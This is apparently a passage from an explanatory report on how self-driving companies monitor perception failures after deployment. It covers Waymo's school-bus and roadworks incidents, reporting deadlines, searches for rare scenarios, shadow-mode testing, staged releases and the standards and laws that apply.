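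Early closure means ending the search once an adequate explanation appears, before checking it against the remaining cases. It is particularly likely when one cause explains many of the failures. Waymo's October explanation was specific and led quickly to a repair, and it was probably correct for some of the events. On 5 December the company said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin had recorded its 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended.

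Waymo kept working on the problem, however. It tested its cars with Austin's buses that month and says it has made further improvements since. Koopman also overstates the number of failed repairs by counting the November update and the December recall separately, when the recall formally covered the update Waymo had already installed. The weaker but still serious charge is that one repair had evidently left some violations unresolved by January.

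The roadworks failures followed a similar pattern. The April incidents involved missed signs at closed ramps, and measures aimed at freeway closures didn't stop vehicles from driving between cones in May. If Waymo had treated all the April and May events as a single failure to recognise signs, it would have missed the faulty priority it later reported. Even the two causes in its June report may not account for the incidents in October and November.

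### When the reporting clocks start

US rules set deadlines for reporting crashes and recalls, but neither deadline limits the time a company spends looking for a cause.

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain collisions involving automated driving or driver assistance. They must now report the most serious within five days of learning of them. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). That crash was separate from the school bus incidents. In the Tesla case, 212 days passed between the crash and the report. A company that can't reliably identify its own crashes may learn of some of them very late, and the reporting period starts only then.

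The order does not cover a vehicle that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. No crash-reporting deadline applied to any of the bus incidents that Waymo described in its recall report, and NHTSA learned of the first one from the news.

A manufacturer must report a recall within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, but it has no fixed deadline for reaching that determination. Waymo's engineers had identified the school-bus behaviour by 30 October at the latest. NHTSA asked on 24 November whether Waymo planned to file a recall, and Waymo's Safety Board decided to do so on 2 December, at least two weeks after every affected vehicle had received the new software. For the first construction-zone recall, 58 days passed between the first Phoenix event and the board's decision on 8 June. The remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged that recall.

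In the school-bus case, an earlier recall report would have given school districts and other robotaxi companies an official description of the fault several weeks sooner. Comparing it with what they had seen might have revealed earlier that some of Austin's videos didn't match the description. The report would not have sped up the repair of Waymo's vehicles. Waymo says it favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

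Frequent updates also complicate the investigation. By the time NHTSA asks about a failure, the fleet may be running different software, and failures may have fallen because of a change that nobody intended as a repair. In the Tesla case, the agency had to widen its investigation to include the updated monitor nearly 28 months after the fatal crash. No one had yet established what was wrong with the original monitor or determined that a defect existed, so the five-day recall clock had not started.

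## Which monitoring practices shorten the delay?

The US sets no deadline for a company to find the cause of a failure, so the delay in diagnosis depends largely on what the company records, counts and labels beforehand. Researchers have measured the benefit of only a few monitoring practices, in terms of accuracy or search quality rather than days saved. The evidence for the other practices comes from expert judgement or individual cases.

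| Delay | Practice | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Failure rates and exposure counts for each slice | Simulations and tests on public datasets |
| Detection | Searching recordings for rare scenarios | Controlled comparisons on public datasets |
| Detection | Recording when a trigger fires | Small tests of the triggers |
| Detection | Running a candidate model silently | Expert judgement |
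| Detection | Collecting reports from schools, police and hospitals | Individual cases, such as Austin's school buses |
| Diagnosis | Version logs, fixed incident categories, a named owner | Expert judgement and individual cases |
| Repair and confirmation | Staged releases and regression tests | Expert judgement |
| Confirmation | A stated number of clean encounters | Statistical theory |

### Counting encounters as well as failures

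Calculating the failure rate in a rare scenario requires counting how often the scenario occurs, which is often easier than counting the failures. The company in the sunny city can work out from a vehicle's clock, position and heading whether the sun was low and ahead, without looking at an image. Suppose its 100 vehicles have 20,000 pedestrian encounters a day. If the share in glare rises from 0.5% to 2%, the daily count goes from 100 to 400, and an engineer could notice on the first clear day, before anyone has labelled anything. The count doesn't show that the detector is missing people, but the company can use it to decide which images to label.

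Monitoring reports should list the number of encounters beside the number of failures for each data slice, because a few encounters without a failure are weak evidence that a detector is reliable. A detector that has missed no one in 12 encounters could still have a miss rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Six years or three months

For many scenarios, counting failures still requires labels. Suppose the company labels 10,000 clips a month and wants to know how well its detector handles wheelchair users, who appear in 0.1% of clips. If it selects clips at random, about 10 a month will include a wheelchair user. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% requires roughly 800 such clips, which would take 80 months to collect.

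Suppose the company spends 1,000 of those labels each month on the results of a search for wheelchairs, and 30% of the results are relevant. That gives it 300 relevant clips a month, so it reaches 800 in under three months on the same labelling budget.

The search needs a large pool. Even a perfect search of 10,000 clips would find only about 10 wheelchair users. The whole fleet's 600,000 encounters a month would include about 600, and the search would have to find half of them.

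### How good are the searches?

A yield of 30% is optimistic for current tools. One test by Embacher and colleagues measured the share of top results that were relevant, checking the top 200 for a class with 200 relevant images, for example. The best model averaged 17.9%. At that yield, 1,000 labels a month would produce about 180 relevant clips, and collecting 800 would take about four and a half months. This is slower than in the example but still much faster than random sampling.

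Small objects are one reason for the poor results. *MINER* (2026), a study of rare-object search, reports that the median object in its test images covers 0.65% of the image. Many search tools compress each image into a single list of numbers, which represents such small details badly. The best model in Embacher and colleagues' tests instead compares the query with 4,096 patches of the image.

Other tools search for events rather than objects. A 2026 competition used 1,000 driving logs, each about 15 seconds long, and 10,000 descriptions of traffic situations. In one entry, *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each description into a short program that checks the positions and movements of tracked objects. For details such as the state of a traffic light, the program calls a second model to examine the images.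 The software runs the program on real logs and summarises the results so that the language model can correct mistakes, such as a condition so strict that nothing meets it. On the validation logs, these and other improvements raised balanced accuracy from 68% to 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant logs that the search accepts and the share of irrelevant logs that it rejects.

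The best log-level score among the leading entries was about 81%, which is of limited use for finding rare events. Suppose a search accepts 81% of relevant clips and rejects 81% of the others. Among 600,000 clips, 600 of which show wheelchair users, it would return 486 relevant clips and about 114,000 irrelevant ones. Only 0.4% of the results would be relevant, about four times the share in a random sample. For 30% of the results to be relevant while the search still finds half of the wheelchair users, it can wrongly accept only about one in 860 irrelevant clips. A tool that ranks its results can come closer to that target, because the company labels only the top of the list.

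An unsupervised search needs no description at all. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, applied one to 100 hours of test drives on European roads. They cut the drives into six-second windows and summarised each by features such as change of speed, rain, strong sun, image blur and the time to a possible collision. An algorithm called an isolation forest then split the data at random values of random features until each window stood alone. Unusual windows need fewer splits, so they get a higher score:

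s = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate a window, and c is the number expected for a dataset of that size. A newer version, Deep Isolation Forest, first passes the features through untrained neural networks with random weights, which can make unusual combinations easier to separate.

The researchers had no human labels to check against, so they wrote rules for which windows should count as unusual, such as those with strong sun and a blurred image. The rules marked 550 windows, about 2% of the data. They marked 84 of the 100 windows that the newer algorithm scored highest, compared with 65 for the ordinary isolation forest and 12 in a random selection.

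The size of the improvement is uncertain. A random 100 should contain about two marked windows, and the researchers don't explain why theirs contained 12. The rules also use the same features as the algorithm, which makes agreement more likely. 84 windows are only 15% of the 550, so the result shows that the top of the list is good, but not how much the search would miss further down.

### When the search misses what the detector misses

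A search may overlook the clips in which the detector failed. Cao and colleagues search the output of a detector and tracker, in which they found missed objects, broken tracks and duplicate boxes. Le and colleagues calculate collision risk only for vehicles that the perception software has detected. If the detector never detects a wheelchair user, neither kind of search can find that person. Searching the images directly avoids this dependence on the detector, but a person who is hard for one vision model to recognise is often hard for another.

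This flaw makes the measured miss rate too low as well as losing clips. Suppose the detector misses 20% of wheelchair users, or 120 of the 600 in a month. The search retrieves 60% of the clips in which the detector found the person but only 10% of those in which it didn't:

| | Clips in the month | Clips the search retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Detector found the person | 480 | 288 |
| Detector missed the person | 120 | 12 |
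| Miss rate | 20% | 4% |

The company collects its 300 clips and concludes that the detector is five times better than it is. Labeling more clips from the same search would make that estimate look more precise without correcting it.

The company can check the search using the 9,000 labels it still assigns to random clips. It finds about nine wheelchair users a month this way, or 108 a year, and can count how many of them the search would have retrieved. In this example, the search would have retrieved about 52 of the 86 the detector found and 2 of the 22 it missed, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The company could also use the two retrieval rates to correct its estimate.

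Another safeguard is to search with information the detector doesn't use, such as the sun's position or lidar data. Another is to track objects backwards in time from later frames, as Cao and colleagues do. If the detector finds a person at 10 metres, tracking can reveal the earlier frames in which it missed the same person at 30 metres. This doesn't help if the detector never finds the person.

### Does targeted data improve the detector?

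The clearest measurement comes from *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (Tsujimoto, 2025), which compared targeted and random training data in equal amounts. Software cropped objects out of nuScenes images and picked out the unusual ones, and a vision-language model described them. Tsujimoto used the descriptions to choose scenes with motorcycles and bicycles, then trained the same 3D detector on different selections and scored each version by average precision.

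| Training data | Motorcycles | Bicycles | Buses | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 24.8 | 4.3 | 54.7 | 39.6 |
| Random 20% | 31.1 | 7.5 | 59.7 | 43.3 |
| Random 10% plus 10% with any rare object | 31.2 | 7.8 | 59.9 | 44.0 |
| Random 10% plus 10% chosen for motorcycles and bicycles | 34.6 | 11.2 | 58.1 | 44.7 |
| All the data | 55.3 | 37.4 | 66.2 | 56.3 |

Scenes chosen for the two target classes, motorcycles and bicycles, improved performance on those classes more than the same number of random scenes. A general search for anything rare brought almost no benefit to either class, so the gain depended on someone naming the classes first. Performance on buses fell slightly, possibly by chance.

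Tsujimoto notes that 20% of the data gave about 80% of the full performance. That is true on average, but for bicycles it gave only 30%.

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) combined a search for rare examples with a method that also learns from unlabelled data. With 16% of the human labels, its detector matched one trained on all the labels, on both common and rare objects. Choosing objects by their predicted size helped with large vehicles but gave worse results overall, because objects can also be unusual in other ways.

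### Closing the loop between failures and data

Closed-loop data collection uses a model's current weaknesses to decide what to record or label next. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, describe a version that runs inside the vehicle. It gives each new recording a value

ψ = V(θ̂, θ*, z)

where θ̂ summarises the data collected so far, θ* is the dataset the company wants, and z describes the new recording. If the company wants 800 low-sun clips and has 50, another one is valuable. Once it has 800, the vehicle can stop saving them. An ordinary novelty detector can't do this, because it keeps comparing new images with the old training data. The design is still a proposal, and its developers leave testing on real vehicles to later work.

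*DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, applies the loop to labelling and training. Engineers select cases where the driving model failed, and a vision-language model and human experts add or correct the labels. The company then trains the model on the corrections and a sample of older data, which helps it keep its existing abilities. The paper highlights a 54% cut in one path-prediction error, but this came from training a small model on several tasks at once, so it doesn't measure the data loop's contribution.

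*DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) generates labelled videos of whatever the perception model currently handles badly, instead of searching for rare recordings. The software then retrains the model and updates the list of weaknesses. It can target only weaknesses that someone has measured.

Large companies already run feedback loops of this kind. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that Tesla's loop has drawn on more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. Waymo uses a critic model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles and feeds those cases into a simulator. Failures still recur at this scale, as Waymo's closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 showed.

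### Triggers and silent models

A vehicle can't keep everything its sensors record, so it uses triggers to select what to save. Reis, Henle and colleagues distinguish rules on raw signals, such as hard braking, from semantic triggers, such as "person with crutches", and from triggers that fire when behaviour differs from the software's prediction. The anomaly monitor that Aslam and colleagues tested is also a trigger.

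Writing a new trigger normally requires a programmer who knows the vehicle's signals, which can delay an investigation that needs different data. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates requests such as "find me pedestrians when it's snowy" into a restricted format. The vehicle checks each condition in turn and saves the current sensor data if all are true.

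In a test on 35 hand-labelled images, these restricted-format triggers missed 34% of the relevant cases. Triggers that the language model wrote as ordinary code missed 24%, and a vision-language model that examined every image missed 25%. With so few images, these differences may be due to chance. The restricted-format triggers ran fastest and were more consistent when the researchers repeated a request. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the detector a trigger calls carry over to the trigger's results.

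In shadow mode, a candidate model receives the same images as the live one but doesn't control the vehicle. The vehicle saves a clip whenever the two models disagree, so nobody has to describe the scenario in advance. Suppose that in 800 encounters with pedestrians in glare, the live model alone misses 100 people, the candidate alone misses 20, and both miss another 60. The vehicle saves 120 clips. Once people have labelled those, the company can calculate that the candidate's miss rate is 10 percentage points lower. It doesn't need to label the other 680 encounters, or 85% of the total, because they don't affect the difference.

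Comparing the live model with the silent candidate doesn't reveal the 60 people whom both miss. These are the most worrying cases, because releasing the candidate wouldn't help them. The comparison also can't show what would have happened if the candidate had been in control, because the vehicle follows the live model's decisions.

### Reports from outside the company

Schools, police and hospitals can supply labels that don't depend on the company's software. A school bus camera records a violation whether or not the passing vehicle recognised the bus, and a biopsy can reveal a cancer that a screening model missed. To use these reports quickly, a company needs a place to receive them and a way to match each report's time and location to the right recording before the vehicle deletes it.

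Outside reports rarely include exposure, and people are more likely to report events that are visible or alarming. But a company can combine them with its own records to estimate how many failures nobody has found. If its monitoring found n₁ failures, an outside source found n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If monitoring finds 20 failures, school cameras find 15, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 (20 × 15 / 5). The two lists together contain 30 failures, so about half would still be unknown. The formula assumes that the two sources find failures independently. If both tend to find the conspicuous ones, the true total is higher than the estimate. Both sources must also count the same kind of event, but Waymo and the Austin school district counted different kinds.

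### Records that speed up diagnosis

For every event, a log should record the versions of the model, its training data, the map and each upstream component, and identify the particular sensors on the vehicle. Suppose half of a fleet has a new release and both halves drive the same routes. If the release made no difference, the chance that nine or more of ten misses would occur on the new software is about 1%. An engineer with version numbers can make this comparison in minutes and suspect a regression the same day. Without them, someone must first work out what each vehicle was running, which NHTSA still couldn't do for Tesla's updated monitor after 17 months.

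Fixed incident categories make it possible to count reports by different people together. They work best if they describe what the vehicle did rather than why. "Passed a stopped bus without slowing" remains correct whatever the cause turns out to be, while "failed to yield because of faulty prediction" includes an early theory that may be wrong. Separate categories for vehicles that never slowed and vehicles that stopped and then drove on might have shown earlier that Waymo's school-bus violations had more than one cause. An "other" category is also necessary, and someone has to read it regularly because new scenarios will first appear there.

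Giving each case a named owner prevents it from waiting between the perception, planning and operations teams, though no controlled study described here shows how much time this saves. An owner who must name a cause within 30 days has a reason to accept the first adequate one, so it is safer to set a deadline for the next step. For example, the owner might have two weeks to reproduce the failure or say which data are missing, and a third week to decide whether the fleet should avoid the scenario during the investigation.

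### Releasing a repair and closing the case

In a staged release, a few vehicles receive the new software before the rest. This catches common failures quickly. If five of the 100 vehicles get an update, they meet about 20 pedestrians in glare a day. If the update doubled the 20% miss rate in glare, the rise would show within two days, after the usual 30 or so labelled encounters. But those five vehicles meet only one wheelchair user a day, so detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the miss rate for wheelchair users would take more than two years.

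Regression tests on stored clips protect rare slices better because, before any vehicle gets the update, the company can run the old and new versions on every rare clip it has collected. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* shows one way to assemble such a test. A language model listed the elements in written descriptions of driving scenes, and software scored each element higher the fewer scenes it appeared in. Elements missing from the descriptions got no score. After ranking the scenes and checking them by hand, the researchers kept 1,000 for measuring what a model forgets during fine-tuning. Developers should keep some clips hidden, or they may gradually tune the model to the test.

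Before the release, the company should also state how many encounters without a miss it will require to close the case. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, it needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

independent encounters. The last column assumes the 100-vehicle fleet, which meets 20 wheelchair users a day.

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss | Time for the fleet to meet them |
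|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 days |

Someone must still find and check these encounters, and a search that shares the detector's blind spots would overlook the ones the detector is most likely to miss. The test is also strict, since a repair that brings the true miss rate down to 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. A company could allow one miss, but it should decide this beforehand and require about 470 encounters.

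It is safer to measure a monitoring period by the number of times the fleet encounters the rare scenario than by the number of weeks. A fleet could drive all summer without illegally passing a stopped school bus because schools were closed. The encounters should also vary in conditions that affect perception, such as the height of the sun or the layout of traffic cones.

### What standards and laws require

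Three technical standards cover road vehicles after deployment, but none sets a deadline for finding the cause of a failure. Companies adopt them voluntarily unless a contract or regulation requires them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any component breaking, such as when a detector can't handle glare, and calls for a process to monitor vehicles in use, evaluate newly discovered risks and act on them. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, requires a written safety case and indicators that show whether its assumptions still hold on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and includes measures during operation. According to Reis, Henle and colleagues, it names several threats to a dataset's suitability, including bias, the reuse of data from a different sensor setup, and data ageing, for example when new kinds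 of vehicle appear.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of it doesn't apply directly to vehicles. It defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from use in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in products listed in Section B of Annex I. That section includes vehicles, and the articles that apply don't include those on monitoring and incident reporting, so those duties have to come from vehicle law.

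For other high-risk systems, Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, 2024). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives shorter limits of 10 days if the incident may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate without delay, but the Act sets no deadline for finding the cause. A serious incident also requires actual harm, such as death, injury or damage to property, so it doesn't include a case where the system fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back in time.

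According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these high-risk rules will not apply to AI in medical scanners and other regulated products until 2 August 2028, though they will apply to the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. By October 2026, only one of the supporting European standards had appeared, on quality management. Even after 2028, under the Act's 2024 text, makers of medical devices will report injuries under medical-device law and use Article 73 only to report infringements of fundamental rights.

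In the United States, FDA guidance addresses the repair delay as well as monitoring. In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on how a manufacturer can describe planned changes to an AI device, and the tests for them, in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application. A draft from January 2025 recommends a plan for monitoring performance in use. Neither document is binding or sets a time limit for diagnosis.

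### Alarm overload, privacy and cost

More alarms can lengthen the detection delay if nobody has time to investigate them. Suppose engineers can examine five alarms a day. A sensitive monitor raises 40 a day, of which two are real, so engineers who choose at random reach one real failure every four days. A stricter monitor raises eight a day, of which one is real. It misses half of the real failures, but engineers reach one about every day and a half. Companies should therefore set thresholds according to how many alarms their staff can review, and rank alarms by possible harm so that engineers review a missed child before a misplaced cone.

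Privacy rules limit how much a company can record and how long it can keep the footage. EU data-protection law still applies under the AI Act. The recordings that matter most for safety often show children at bus stops or people in accidents, and triggered recording reduces total footage but concentrates on such moments. Blurring faces protects people but changes the image, so a replay may no longer reproduce the miss. Deleting footage after 30 days can remove the evidence before anyone notices a pattern. A reasonable compromise is to keep unaltered clips only for suspected failures, with strict limits on access, and to keep exposure counts without images for everything else.

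The cost of monitoring depends mostly on labelling and on moving data from vehicles. Labelling the images for Embacher and colleagues took eight months, with at least two reviews of each image. A company that starts such a project after noticing a pattern could add most of a year to the diagnosis, so important slices of the data are worth labelling in advance. Version numbers, sun angles and incident categories take up almost no storage, so a company can record them for every encounter, including those that nobody yet has a reason to examine.
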